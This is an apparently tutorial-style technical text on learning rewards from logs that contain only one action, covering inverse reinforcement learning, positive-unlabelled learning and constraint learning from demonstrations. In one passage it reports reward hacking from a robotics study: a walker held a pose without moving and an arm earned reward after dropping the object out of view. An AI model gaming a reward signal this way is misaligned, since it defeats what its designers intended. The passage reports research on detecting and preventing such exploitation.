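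In the running example, "always A" earns 0.56 and the best policy earns 0.68. The true rewards are therefore not feasible, but grading gives them a score of only 0.12, the gap between the two policies. An analyst who allowed the system to fall short by up to 0.12 would keep the true rewards, but would also keep all the rewards under which A is better and rewards under which B is better by 0.12 everywhere. The analyst could then no longer conclude that A is at least as good as B, which was the only firm conclusion that the assumption of perfect choice supported.

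When actions lead to later states, a fixed log may not determine even the score of a given reward. Lazzati and colleagues prove this with two worlds in which an expert always takes A and reaches a state worth 0. In one world, B leads to the same state, so the expert's score is 0. In the other, B leads to a state worth 1, so the score is 1. Even an infinite log of A would be the same in both worlds, so a learner can report only the best and worst scores that the data allow.

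### If the chooser sometimes makes mistakes

People don't always choose the better option, and their mistakes are informative. Someone who picks A 90% of the time probably cares more about the difference than someone who picks it 55% of the time. The usual model is

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d}},\qquad d=\frac{\mu(A)-\mu(B)}{\text{noise scale}}.$$

If the two rewards are equal, $d$ is 0 and the chooser picks each action half the time. As $d$ grows, the chooser picks B less often, but the probability of picking B never reaches 0.

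Now suppose the log contains $n$ independent choices, all of them A. Their probability, as a function of $d$, is

$$L(d)=\bigl(1+e^{-d}\bigr)^{-n},\qquad \frac{d}{dd}\log L(d)=\frac{n}{1+e^{d}}>0.$$

The slope is positive everywhere, so a larger gap always makes the logged choices more likely. The likelihood approaches 1 but never reaches it, so no finite $d$ is the best estimate.

We can still rule out small gaps. A 95% lower limit is the value of $d$ at which $n$ choices of A in a row would have a probability of exactly 5%. Setting $L(d)=0.05$ gives

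$$d_{\min}=-\log\bigl(0.05^{-1/n}-1\bigr),$$

which is close to $\log(n/3)$ for large $n$.

| Choices, all of them A | 95% lower limit on $d$ | Share of B at that limit | Upper limit on $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.9 | 95% | None |
| 10 | 1.1 | 26% | None |
| 100 | 3.5 | 3% | None |
| 1,000 | 5.8 | 0.3% | None |
| 1,000,000 | 12.7 | 0.0003% | None |

From 100 choices upwards, each tenfold increase in data raises the lower limit by about 2.3. If we analyse the two kinds of request separately, the limit is 5.3 for the 600 requests of kind 1 and 4.9 for the 400 of kind 2. Kind 1 has the higher limit only because it has more requests.

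These limits are also in units of the noise scale, which can't be determined from the log. A gap of 5.8 units is a reward difference of 0.58 if the scale is 0.1, and 0.0058 if it is 0.001. When both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the difference cannot exceed 1, so a limit of 5.8 implies only that the noise scale is at most about 0.17. The difference could still be close to zero if the noise scale is very small. The analyst needs information about the noise scale from another source to put a useful lower limit on the difference.

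### Where a finite answer comes from

Software that fits this model will usually report a finite gap anyway. One source of the number is a prior, a probability distribution that describes the analyst's beliefs about $d$ before seeing the data. Suppose it is a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation $\sigma$. The most probable value of $d$ after seeing the log then maximises

$$-n\log\bigl(1+e^{-d}\bigr)-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

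so it solves $d\,(1+e^{d})=n\sigma^2$. The second term also appears in machine learning as a regulariser, a penalty that discourages large parameters.

| Standard deviation of the prior | Estimate of $d$ from 100 choices | Estimate of $d$ from 1,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 3.4 | 5.2 |
| 10 | 7.2 | 9.3 |

With 1,000 choices, the estimate varies almost sixfold with the prior. The formula depends only on $n\sigma^2$, so making the prior ten times wider has the same effect as collecting a hundred times more data. A flat prior gives no answer, because the likelihood stays near 1 for all large $d$, so the probabilities can't add up to 1.

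Without a prior, the estimate of $d$ depends on when training stops. If gradient descent starts at $d=0$ and follows the average slope with a step size of 1, it reaches about 4.6 after 100 steps and 6.9 after 1,000, and it never converges. All of these estimates are positive, so A ranks higher under each of them. The differences between them would matter only to someone who read the estimate as a measurement of how much better A is.

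### Two explanations for the same noise

Economists and roboticists arrived at this choice model separately. In the dynamic discrete choice models used in econometrics, each action's value gets a random shock every time a choice is made. The chooser sees these shocks, which are hidden from the analyst, and takes the action with the highest total. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve often used for extreme values, the formula above gives the share of times that the chooser takes A.

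Maximum-entropy IRL assumes instead that the chooser values variety. With two actions and rewards in units of the noise scale, the chooser picks the probability $q$ of taking A that maximises

$$q\,\mu(A)+(1-q)\,\mu(B)-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q).$$

The last two terms are the entropy of the choice, which measures its randomness. The maximum is where $\log\frac{q}{1-q}=\mu(A)-\mu(B)$, the same formula as before.

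The match extends to decisions with later consequences. Kang shows that both models lead to the equations

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')],\quad V(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)},\quad \pi(a\mid s)=e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)},$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The proof assumes that the shocks have mean zero and a scale of 1 and that entropy has a weight of 1. A different mean shifts all the values by a constant and leaves the choices unchanged. No log of states and actions can tell the two models apart, so an analyst can't use one to check the other.

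Under either model, a chooser with finite rewards will eventually take B. In the first, a large enough shock eventually favours B. In the second, a chooser who always took A could gain by adding a little randomness. With a gap of 5.8, the chooser would take B about once in 330 requests. If the system's code returns A for every request, both models are wrong about that system, whatever rewards we use.

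### Fixing one reward in advance

Even a log with plenty of both actions leaves the reward partly open. With $n$ states and $k$ actions there are $nk$ unknown rewards, but the choice probabilities in each state add up to 1, so the policy supplies only $n(k-1)$ independent numbers. Cao and colleagues prove that the remaining $n$ numbers are completely free. For any function $v(s)$ the analyst cares to choose, exactly one reward produces the observed policy and has $v$ as its value function:

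$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[v(s')].$$

Here too, rewards are in units of the noise scale. The choices show which actions look better in a state, but not how much of that advantage comes from immediate reward and how much from later rewards.

The classic remedy in economics is to fix the reward of one action, the anchor, in every state. For example, an analyst of shopping decisions might set the reward of buying nothing to zero. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that an anchor determines all the other rewards, provided the analyst also knows the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor. Kang sets out the proof for an anchor $a_s$ with reward zero, and it amounts to a recipe:

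1. Solve $V(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a_s)}[V(s')]-\log\pi(a_s\mid s)$ for $V$. The equation has exactly one solution if the anchor's probability stays above some positive minimum.
2. Compute $Q(s,a)=V(s)+\log\pi(a\mid s)$ for every action.
3. Subtract the value of what follows: $r(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'\sim P(\cdot\mid s,a)}[V(s')]$.

In a one-step problem, the recipe reduces to $r(a)=\log\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(a_s)}$. If the chooser takes A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, and B is the anchor, A's reward is $\log 9$, or about 2.2. If A is the anchor instead, B's reward is about −2.2, so A's reward is still about 2.2 higher than B's.

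If the policy always takes A, the recipe fails with either action as the anchor, because the inferred gap between A and B is infinite. If B is the anchor, step 1 contains $-\log 0$, which makes A's reward infinite. If A is the anchor, step 1 works and gives $V=0$ everywhere, but step 2 gives B a value of $\log 0$, or minus infinity. In problems with later states, the recipe also requires knowing where B leads, which the data don't show.

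Analysts sometimes avoid the infinity by adding a small count to each action before computing the probabilities, which amounts to using another prior. For 1,000 choices of A, adding 1 to each count gives a gap of 6.9, adding 0.5 gives 7.6, and adding 0.01 gives 11.5.

Measuring the anchor's reward doesn't help either. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) note in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that an analyst could set the anchor from separate data that include rewards. The full log in the running example has such data for A, with averages of 0.8 and 0.2. Using these averages would put A's reward on the right scale, but B's would still be infinitely far below it.

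### Comparing policies without an anchor

An analyst who only wants to compare policies may not need an anchor. van der Laan and colleagues prove that the logarithm of the observed choice probability, $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, can replace the unknown reward. Every policy's value is then off by the same amount, so the differences between policies are correct. In the 90% example, A scores −0.1 and B scores −2.3, a difference of 2.2 as before. The same method can estimate how much a chooser would lose if an option became unavailable.

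The proof requires every action's probability to stay above some positive minimum. In a log that contains only A, the stand-in reward is 0 for A and minus infinity for B, so any policy that ever takes B has a value of minus infinity. This penalty is larger than the one from pessimism in the previous section, which never scored B below the minimum reward.

### When a zero anchor stops being harmless

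Kang describes the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it fixes where zero lies without limiting which preferences the model can represent. This holds when the analyst wants to reproduce the behaviour or predict it in the same environment, because every reward that fits the choices then leads to the same policy. An anchor differs from the zero default for logged rewards, because moving the anchor shifts the inferred rewards of the other actions with it.

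Inferring reward from the choice can fail when the environment changes. Suppose a doctor gives a patient drug A or drug B in the morning, and only A stabilises the patient. In the evening the doctor again gives A or B, but by then the choice makes no difference, and the reward is 2 if the patient is stable and 0 otherwise. There are no other rewards and no discounting. If the doctor is a noisy chooser with a noise scale of 1, the doctor gives A with probability $1/(1+e^{-2})$, or 88%, in the morning and gives each drug half the time in the evening.

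An analyst who sees only the choices and sets B's reward to zero in every state infers the rewards on the right.

| Situation | True reward | Reward with B fixed at zero |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A in the morning | 0 | 2 |
| Drug B in the morning | 0 | 0 |
| Either drug in the evening, patient stable | 2 | 0 |
| Either drug in the evening, patient unstable | 0 | 0 |

Both columns give the same predicted 88%, but the anchor assigns the reward to the drug instead of the patient's health. In a ward where patients resist A and respond to B, the true reward is 2 higher for B, but the inferred reward is still 2 higher for A. A system trained on the inferred reward would therefore choose A and leave every patient unstable.

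The zero anchor caused the error because giving B to a stable patient in the evening actually earned 2. If B had earned nothing in every state, the inferred reward would have been right in both wards. So when a reward has to work in a new environment, a zero anchor is a factual claim that someone should check. Van der Laan and colleagues make the same point about their stand-in reward, which is generally unreliable for comparing policies under new transition probabilities or a new discount factor.

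In *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026) study the case where the analyst has already chosen an anchor action. Their error bounds require that the demonstrator take the anchor action with some minimum probability and that the logarithms of the choice probabilities stay bounded. Data containing only action A violate the first condition if B is the anchor, and they violate the second condition whether the anchor is A or B.

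They tested their methods in a sepsis simulator with 128 states and 8 treatment combinations. The learner inferred a reward from 2,500 simulated episodes of expert treatment, with "no treatment" as the anchor, then used it to plan under altered patient dynamics. Estimating the reward first and the new plan second gave an error of 83.4 in the predicted values, while estimating them together cut it to 6.7. The resulting policy improved much less, and its shortfall from the best policy fell from 0.171 to 0.168.

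In the simulator, errors at the anchor also spread to the recovered rewards, because the joint method measures every reward against "no treatment". One version of the method had an error of 489 for "no treatment" and 18.6 in the recovered rewards, while another had errors of 122 and 4.8. Both versions produced equally good policies, so these errors did little harm in this simulator. The experiment doesn't measure the harm from a false anchor, because it treats the anchored reward as the true one.

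Assuming that reward depends only on the state would have worked in the doctor example, because it rules out a reward for the drug itself. Adversarial IRL, a popular method, trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the learner's and relies on this assumption to recover a reward that transfers. Kang shows that the method also needs deterministic transitions, data that connect the states well enough, and training that reaches an exact optimum. If any of these conditions fails, the reward is ambiguous again.

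Watching the same chooser in a second environment is a more direct check. Cao and colleagues prove that two sufficiently different environments determine the reward up to a constant, if the chooser takes every action with positive probability in both. If our doctor moved to the new ward and switched to B, the analyst would learn that the doctor values stable patients and not drug A. A log that contains only A can't provide this evidence, because it contains no switch.

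### When repetition is not evidence of preference

All these methods assume that each row records a choice between A and B, which is false if the system follows a hard-coded rule. If an engineer once compared the two actions and then programmed the system to return A, the 1,000 rows reflect only one decision. The 95% lower limit on $d$ then falls from 5.8 to −2.9, so B could be much better than A. If the engineer never considered B, the log contains no choice between the two.

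Habit has a similar but milder effect. Suppose a clinician reconsiders the treatment for about one patient in a hundred and otherwise repeats the previous treatment. A thousand patients then represent about ten decisions, and the limit is 1.1. If B was unavailable, the probability of A is 1 whatever $d$ is, so the likelihood is flat and those rows should not count.

A long unbroken run can be evidence against deliberate choice. Suppose an analyst is 99% sure that the system is a noisy chooser with $d=2$ and gives a 1% chance that it follows a fixed rule of always choosing A. The noisy chooser would produce 100 A's in a row about three times in a million, while the rule would do so every time, so after seeing such a run the analyst should be more than 99.9% sure of the rule. A chooser with a very large $d$ would explain the run just as well as the rule, and more A's would not distinguish the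 two.

In the running example, the system takes A in kind 2 by a fixed rule. Treating those 400 rows as independent choices would give 95% confidence that A beats B by at least 4.9 noise units, when B is better by 0.3 on the reward scale. Before using any of these methods, the analyst should ask the people who built or ran the system how often someone had B as a real option and turned it down, because only those occasions count towards $n$.

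## Adding unlabelled data: positive-unlabelled learning

A learner that can't rely on the chooser's judgment may be able to find more data instead. Organisations often have a few records that someone has marked as good and many that nobody has reviewed. Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning trains a classifier on both, and the classifier's score can serve as a reward.

Medical records are a typical source of such data. Bekker and Davis (2018), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, point out that a record lists the diseases a doctor has diagnosed, but many people with diabetes are undiagnosed. A classifier that treats every undiagnosed patient as healthy will repeat the doctors' missed diagnoses.

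### Estimating errors on negatives without any negatives

The unlabelled pool is a mixture of positives and negatives. Let $\alpha$ be the class prior, the share of the pool that is positive, and let $\ell_-(x)$ be the loss the classifier would incur on example $x$ if $x$ were negative. The average of $\ell_-$ over the pool is then a weighted average over the two groups:

$$\mathbb E_U[\ell_-]=\alpha\,\mathbb E_P[\ell_-]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_N[\ell_-],$$

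where $U$, $P$ and $N$ stand for the pool, the positives and the negatives. Moving the positives' share to the other side gives

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb E_N[\ell_-]=\mathbb E_U[\ell_-]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_P[\ell_-].$$

The right side needs only the pool, the known positives and $\alpha$. Adding the loss on positives, $\alpha\,\mathbb E_P[\ell_+]$, gives the classifier's total loss.

Suppose a classifier accepts 90% of the known positives and 41% of the unlabelled pool. If 30% of the pool is positive (a prior of 0.3), accepted positives make up 0.3 × 90% = 27% of the pool. The rest of the accepted 41%, which is 14% of the pool, must be negatives. Negatives make up 70% of the pool, so the false-positive rate is 14/70, or 20%.

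| Class prior | Accepted positives, share of pool | Accepted negatives, share of pool | False-positive rate | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 27% | 14% | 20% | 17% |
| 0.4 | 36% | 5% | 8% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 45% | −4% | −8% | 1% |

The last row is impossible, because a classifier can't accept a negative number of examples. Someone who looked only at the total error could miss this, since 1% looks like an excellent result.

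### When the estimate falls below zero

A negative estimate can mean that the assumed prior is too high, but it can also come from overfitting. Suppose a neural network memorises 100 known positives, accepts those and rejects everything in the pool. With a prior of 0.5, the formula estimates its error as 0 + 0 − 0.5, or −50%. Its true error is 50%, because it misses every new positive.

Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, stop the estimated loss on negatives from falling below zero:

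$$\alpha\,\mathbb E_P[\ell_+]+\max\bigl\{0,\ \mathbb E_U[\ell_-]-\alpha\,\mathbb E_P[\ell_-]\bigr\}.$$

During training, if the second term falls too far below zero on a batch, the algorithm takes a step in the opposite direction to undo some of the overfitting. For any fixed classifier, the corrected estimate is too high on average, but this bias shrinks exponentially as the amount of data grows.

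They tested the correction on handwritten digits, with even digits as positives. They trained the PU classifiers on 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled digits, and an ordinary classifier on 100 even and 50 odd digits, all labelled. Without the correction, the PU classifier had a lower test loss than the ordinary one early in training but a higher one by the end. With the correction, it finished with the lowest loss of the three.

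Unlabelled data can therefore be more useful than a few labelled negatives. For models that are not too flexible, Kiryo and colleagues cite a result that PU learning has the tighter error bound when

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{n_P}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}}<\frac{1-\alpha}{\sqrt{n_N}},$$

where each $n$ is the number of examples of that type. With the sample sizes above and a prior of 0.5, the left side is 0.054 and the right side is 0.071.

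The correction doesn't fix a wrong prior. In the last row of the table, it would replace −4% with 0, as if the classifier never accepted a negative. Kiryo and colleagues assume that the prior is known.

### Why the pool doesn't determine the class prior

In the example, any prior from 0 up to 0.41/0.90, or about 0.46, implies a false-positive rate between 0 and 1. A better classifier can lower this ceiling, for instance to 0.40 if it accepted 90% of the positives and only 36% of the pool. But no classifier can rule out a prior of zero, because the pool might consist entirely of negatives, some of which look just like positives, so the data do not identify the class prior. Bekker and Davis describe the ambiguity in terms of labels, since an example may lack one either because positives are rare or because the labellers marked few of them.

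Further assumptions can make the true prior identifiable. The weakest that Bekker and Davis list is that the negative distribution is not a mixture containing the positive distribution. The true prior is then the lowest upper bound that any classifier could establish with unlimited data.

A stronger assumption is that some recognisable group contains only positives. Suppose the reviewer in the running example, who marked 300 successes, knows that one customer's requests always succeed. If the reviewer marked 54% of that customer's requests, and marked successes at the same rate everywhere, there were about 300/0.54, or 556, successes in total, close to the true number of 560.

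The learner also doesn't need the prior if a simple rule separates the classes perfectly. Mansouri and colleagues restate a theorem from 2002 for this case. The learner considers the candidate rules that accept every known positive and picks the one that accepts the fewest pool examples. The chosen rule has a low error with high probability, given enough data, if the candidates include the true rule and are not too varied.

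### Which positives get labels

These calculations treat the known positives as a random sample of all positives. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, state the assumption formally. Let $y=1$ mean that an example is positive and $s=1$ that it has a label. Every positive has the same probability $c$ of getting a label, whatever its features $x$:

$$P(s=1\mid x,\,y=1)=c.$$

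Only positives get labels, so $P(s=1\mid x)=c\,P(y=1\mid x)$, and therefore

$$P(y=1\mid x)=\frac{P(s=1\mid x)}{c}.$$

A classifier can learn $P(s=1\mid x)$ by treating every unlabelled example as negative. Its probabilities are too low by the factor $c$, but it still ranks examples correctly.

Elkan and Noto estimate $c$ by averaging the classifier's output over labelled examples. In a simulation with 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, where a fifth of the positives had labels, their estimate was 0.193 and the true value was 0.2. But Kiryo and colleagues point out that this approach also assumes an example's features fully determine whether it is positive.

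In the running example, the kind of request does leave doubt about whether it succeeded. If the reviewer marked 300 of the 560 successes at random, $c$ is 0.54. A classifier given only the kind of request predicts a 43% chance of a mark for kind 1 and 11% for kind 2. Its average prediction over the marked rows is about 0.38. Using that as the estimate of $c$ would imply that 78% of requests succeeded, when the true share is 56%.

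Which positives get labelled is often not random either. Bekker and Davis note that an ad's position affects whether people click on it, and that patients with severe symptoms are more likely to see a doctor. If we know how a positive's features affect its chance of being labelled, we can correct for this bias. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, found that allowing for such bias improved their classifiers even without knowledge of how the labels arose. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* (2025) proposes a more general assumption about labelling, as an alternative to estimating each positive's chance of being labelled.

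### When every known positive contains A

A log that contains only action A breaks the random-labelling assumption whenever action B would sometimes succeed. Suppose each example is a context and an action, and is positive if the action succeeded. Every labelled positive then contains A, so a positive example with B can never be labelled.

Suppose the learner also obtains 1,000 unreviewed records from another office, where staff took A and B equally often in the same mix of requests. A succeeded in 280 of its 500 cases and B in 250 of its 500, so the true class prior is 0.53.

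The rule "accept every A and reject every B" is wrong about 470 of the 1,000 records, because it accepts 220 failed A's and rejects 250 successful B's. But it accepts 100% of the known positives and 50% of the pool, which puts the ceiling on the prior at 0.5 and wrongly rules out the true prior. With a prior of 0.5, the formula gives the rule a false-positive rate of zero and no missed positives.

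Changing the prior doesn't stop the learner from scoring B as bad. No known positive contains B, so accepting an example with B never lowers the estimated error, and without the non-negative correction it always raises it. B's bad score comes from how people collected the labels, much as it did with the zero default.

Hiding the action from the classifier prevents this, but then A and B get the same score in the same context, so the score can't help choose between them in a one-step problem. Hiding the action can work when actions lead to later states and the reward depends only on the state. B then scores well if, in the pool, it leads to states like those in the known positives.

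If the pool contains no B either, it provides no evidence about B, because every term in the PU formula is an average over the known positives or the pool.

### Rewards from demonstrations and unlabelled experience

Robotics researchers have used PU learning to infer rewards from demonstrations. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) addresses a weakness in generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). Like adversarial IRL, GAIL rewards the learner for behaviour that a classifier misclassifies as the expert's. As the learner improves, the classifier is still trained to label the learner's successes as negative, so it starts to rely on irrelevant details such as the lighting.

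Xu and Denil treated the learner's behaviour as an unlabelled mixture of successes and failures. They tested this on a simulated two-legged walker and on a robot arm that had to lift a banana-shaped object or stack one cube on another. They used 50 demonstrations for walking and for lifting, and 200 for stacking. The classifier received camera images but not actions.

All the methods came close to the expert at walking. At lifting, plain GAIL failed from the start. GAIL with heavily altered training images worked, but the non-negative PU version learned faster and came close to the expert. At stacking, the PU version beat GAIL by a wide margin but did not reach the expert's level.

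The classifiers' results in the lifting task support the explanation. As training went on, GAIL's classifier kept recognising the demonstrations it had trained on but recognised fewer new ones. The PU classifier recognised every demonstration in both sets throughout training. Both classifiers rejected nearly all of a separate set of failures.

The researchers chose the class prior by trial and error. On the lifting task, a low prior made the classifier label everything a failure, a high one made it label everything a success, and 0.5 worked best. They acknowledge that a fixed prior isn't strictly correct, since the share of successes should rise as the learner improves.

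They also applied this method to a different problem, in which a reward model trained on scored examples gives high rewards to situations unlike any of them. Here, "positive" meant that the reward model was reliable, and the system set the reward to zero wherever the classifier labelled the model unreliable. Without this safeguard, the walker held a walking pose but didn't move, and the arm earned reward after dropping the object out of the camera's view. With it, lifting policies did about as well as those trained on the true rewards. The safeguard is a form of pessimism, so it also gives no reward to good outcomes that look unfamiliar.

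The learners in these experiments kept collecting new data. *Offline Learning from Demonstrations and Unlabeled Experience* (Żołna, Novikov and colleagues, 2020) adapted the approach to a fixed log. Its method, ORIL, trains a reward model on demonstrations and unlabelled episodes, uses it to score every recorded step, and then applies offline reinforcement learning.

They tested it on four tasks with a simulated robot arm, each with 8,000 recorded episodes, of which 161 to 298 served as demonstrations. The table gives the average total reward on two of the tasks, out of a maximum of 400.

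| Method | Slide | Stack banana |
|---|---|---|
| Imitate the demonstrations only | 181 | 129 |
| Imitate every episode | 103 | 210 |
| Reward 1 for demonstrations, 0 for the rest | 58 | 208 |
| Learned reward without PU learning | 173 | 232 |
| ORIL, with PU learning | 214 | 257 |
| True rewards | 312 | 300 |

ORIL beat the better form of imitation by about 20% on both tasks. On the banana task, much of the gain came from learning a reward, even without PU learning. On the sliding task, the learned reward helped only when trained with PU learning. The method in the third row, which resembles the zero labels for unlabelled steps described earlier, did worse than the learned rewards on both tasks.

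On nine other control tasks, some with only one to four demonstrations, ORIL did best on five, roughly matched imitation of every episode on three, and did worse on one. It was also less sensitive to bad data. When the researchers added poor episodes to the data for a walking task, ORIL's score went from 829 to 836, while the score for imitation of every episode fell from 396 to 248.

These experiments suited PU learning in two ways. The researchers picked the demonstrations at random from the successful episodes, so the random-labelling assumption held by design, whereas a human expert's demonstrations might differ from the successes in the pool. The pool also contained varied behaviour, including other ways of acting in similar states.

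The prior was less exact. Żołna and colleagues set it to 0.5 throughout, but report that about a quarter of the arm episodes succeeded. They also say that each success had a one-in-sixteen chance of becoming a demonstration. Given their demonstration counts, that would mean between about a third and 60% of episodes succeeded, depending on the task. ORIL's good results suggest that it can tolerate some error in the prior.

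### Recent uses of unlabelled pools

Later work applies the same loss to other kinds of positives. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (Yang and Pajarinen, 2025) trains robots to reach many different goals from one fixed log. A goal that the robot reached later in the same episode is a positive, and a randomly chosen goal is unlabelled. A PU classifier estimates which random goals are reachable, and training then concentrates on those. This improved results on six simulated manipulation tasks, by nearly 50% on one. However, a goal that is reachable only by combining parts of different episodes is never labelled, so the positives are not a random sample of the reachable goals.

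*Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses one user's past writing as the positives and other people's writing as the unlabelled pool. Treating the pool as negative would penalise a language model for things that all good answers share, such as staying on topic. Ma and colleagues use the non-negative loss to reduce this penalty, and report better results than existing methods on five writing tasks. The pool contains none of the target user's texts, so it isn't literally a mixture of positives and negatives, and they reinterpret the class prior as a measure of how much the users' preferences overlap. This is a sensible way to tune the method, but the original proof that the loss is unbiased doesn't automatically apply.

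Kou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reinforcement Learning Distillation for On-Premise Small Models*, use ideas from PU learning without a class prior. A large model answers each question once, and that answer serves as the positive example. A small model then writes several answers, scores them using the large model's answer as a reference, and trains to favour the ones it scored highest. In tests on writing, mathematics and image captioning, this beat both imitating the large model's answers and using the large model as a judge. They prove that the training signal preserves the order of the small model's scores, but not that the scores are right, so training will still favour other answers over a good one that the small model undervalues.

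*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) speeds up PU learning with a pretrained model that takes the labelled positives and the pool as input and classifies the pool without further training. The model had higher average accuracy than four standard methods on 20 test problems. Pretraining can't make the class prior identifiable, so the model presumably relies on regularities in the problems it trained on.

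Unlabelled experience can also help when people supply the missing actions. In *Old Experience, New Lessons* (Li, Della Santina and Kober, 2026), a person sometimes corrects a robot. Later versions of the robot's policy, trained on those corrections, propose new actions for old situations, and the method keeps the proposals on which successive versions agree. On a real tomato-picking task, the robot succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 40% for a method that had the same human feedback but didn't relabel old experience. This isn't strictly PU learning, and it depends on corrections that show what the robot should have done, which a log containing only A doesn't have.

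### Learning from bad examples and a pool

Sometimes the labelled examples are the bad ones, such as recorded car accidents or chatbot replies that users reported. *SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns from a few unsafe trajectories (records of whole runs) and a larger pool of safe and unsafe ones. Neither set includes rewards or safety costs.

Their method compares groups of trajectories. If a share $a$ of the pool is safe, a random group of $K$ trajectories from the pool contains at least one safe one with probability

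$$1-(1-a)^K.$$

If $a$ is 10%, this probability is 10% for a single trajectory, 81% for a group of 16 and 99.9% for a group of 64. The method trains a cost function to assign a higher average cost to groups of known unsafe trajectories than to groups from the pool. It then imitates the trajectories in the pool, giving less weight to those with a high estimated cost.

This avoids having to know the class prior, but the proof assumes that all unsafe trajectories have similar costs. Otherwise, a group of mildly unsafe trajectories could have a lower cost than a group that was drawn from the pool and contained a safe trajectory.

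Burnwal and colleagues tested the method on six simulated tasks with 50 unsafe trajectories and a pool of 200. Its policies were safer than those of four other methods on three tasks with speed limits and on one navigation task. It was competitive on the other two navigation tasks, though a method that learns from rankings was safer on one of them. The researchers reported that its median performance across all six tasks was 3.7 times better than that of the best alternative.

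When the log contains only A, this approach makes the opposite error to PU learning. If the known unsafe trajectories contain only A and the pool contains both actions, the cost function takes the action as input, so it can separate the two sets by giving A a high cost and B a low one. The resulting policy then favours B even if B is more dangerous than A.

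## Constructing negative examples from demonstrations alone

The methods in the previous section need unreviewed records or examples that people have marked as bad. A learner with only demonstrations can still construct negative examples if it has another source of information. If it is given the cost of each option, it can treat the lower-cost options that the demonstrator passed over as negative examples. If it can make its own attempts, it can assume that they are worse than the demonstrations. If it is given a limited list of candidate rewards that includes the true one, it can use each demonstration to discount some of the others.

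### Cheaper routes that the demonstrator avoided

Suppose a delivery driver takes a 10 km route when a 7 km route satisfies every rule in the learner's model. If the driver wants the shortest permitted route, the 7 km route must break a rule missing from the model, such as a weight limit on a bridge. The 7 km route can therefore serve as a negative example, even though it isn't in the recorded data.

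Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, turned this reasoning into an algorithm for robots. The learner must know the cost that the demonstrator is minimising, how the robot moves, the limits on its controls, and the start and goal of each task. It doesn't know which states are unsafe, but it assumes that the same states are unsafe in every task. The algorithm works as follows:

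1. Generate trajectories that reach the goal more cheaply than the demonstration and satisfy every known rule. The sampler starts from one such trajectory, picks a random direction of change, moves a random distance that keeps the trajectory cheap and permitted, and repeats.
2. Divide the space into cells and give each cell $z$ an unknown value $O(z)$, equal to 1 if the cell is unsafe and 0 if it is safe.
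3. Search for values that satisfy

$$\sum_{z\in\text{demonstration}}O(z)=0,\qquad \sum_{z\in\text{cheaper trajectory}}O(z)\ge 1$$

for every demonstration and every cheaper trajectory.

Several sets of values may satisfy these conditions. The algorithm finds the cells that must be unsafe by assuming each cell in turn is safe and checking whether a solution still exists.

A trajectory that scores better than the demonstration shows only that at least one of its cells is unsafe. If the 7 km route uses streets P, Q and R, the driver may be avoiding any one of them or several. If the driver uses P and Q on another delivery, R must be the street they are avoiding. The algorithm also samples trajectories that differ from the demonstration only over a short stretch, which leaves fewer cells that could be unsafe.

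Chou and colleagues illustrated the benefit on a grid of 25 cells with a U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstration, there are about 34 million possible sets of unsafe cells.

| Demonstrations | Sets consistent with the demonstrations | Sets also consistent with the cheaper routes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

More demonstrations would not distinguish between the last three sets. The sets differ only in two cells, and no task has a better route that passes through just one of those cells.

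In general, the learner can prove that a state is unsafe only if it knows that every other state on the trajectory is safe, so it can only do this for states at most one step from a safe one. A learner that sees a detour around a lake can therefore prove that the water near the shore is unsafe, but not that the water in the middle is.

Rules about a single measurable feature can be much easier to learn. From one demonstration on simulated hills, the algorithm exactly recovered the rule that a robot must avoid slopes of 0.05 or more. In a harder test with a simulated car, it marked some safe cells as unsafe because more efficient trajectories through the obstacle also crossed areas that no demonstration had covered. The researchers consider the grid the method's largest shortcoming because it scales poorly to rules that involve many variables.

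### When the demonstrator is not perfectly efficient

People don't always find the cheapest permitted route. If a demonstration with cost $c$ may cost up to a fraction $\delta$ more than the best one, only trajectories that cost less than

$$\frac{c}{1+\delta}$$

are certain to break an unknown rule. With $\delta=0.25$, the cutoff for the 10 km route is 8 km, so the 7 km route still counts as a negative example. With $\delta=0.5$, the cutoff is 6.7 km and the 7 km route proves nothing.

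The learner can use the less certain cases by giving each trajectory a probability of being unsafe. Chou and colleagues did this with demonstrations from people steering a simulated car around a box and between trees. They treated any trajectory with a cost below 90% of the demonstration's as certainly unsafe, and lowered the probability steadily to zero as the cost approached 100%. The recovered map had the largest error of all their experiments, which they expected because some of the inferred labels would be wrong.

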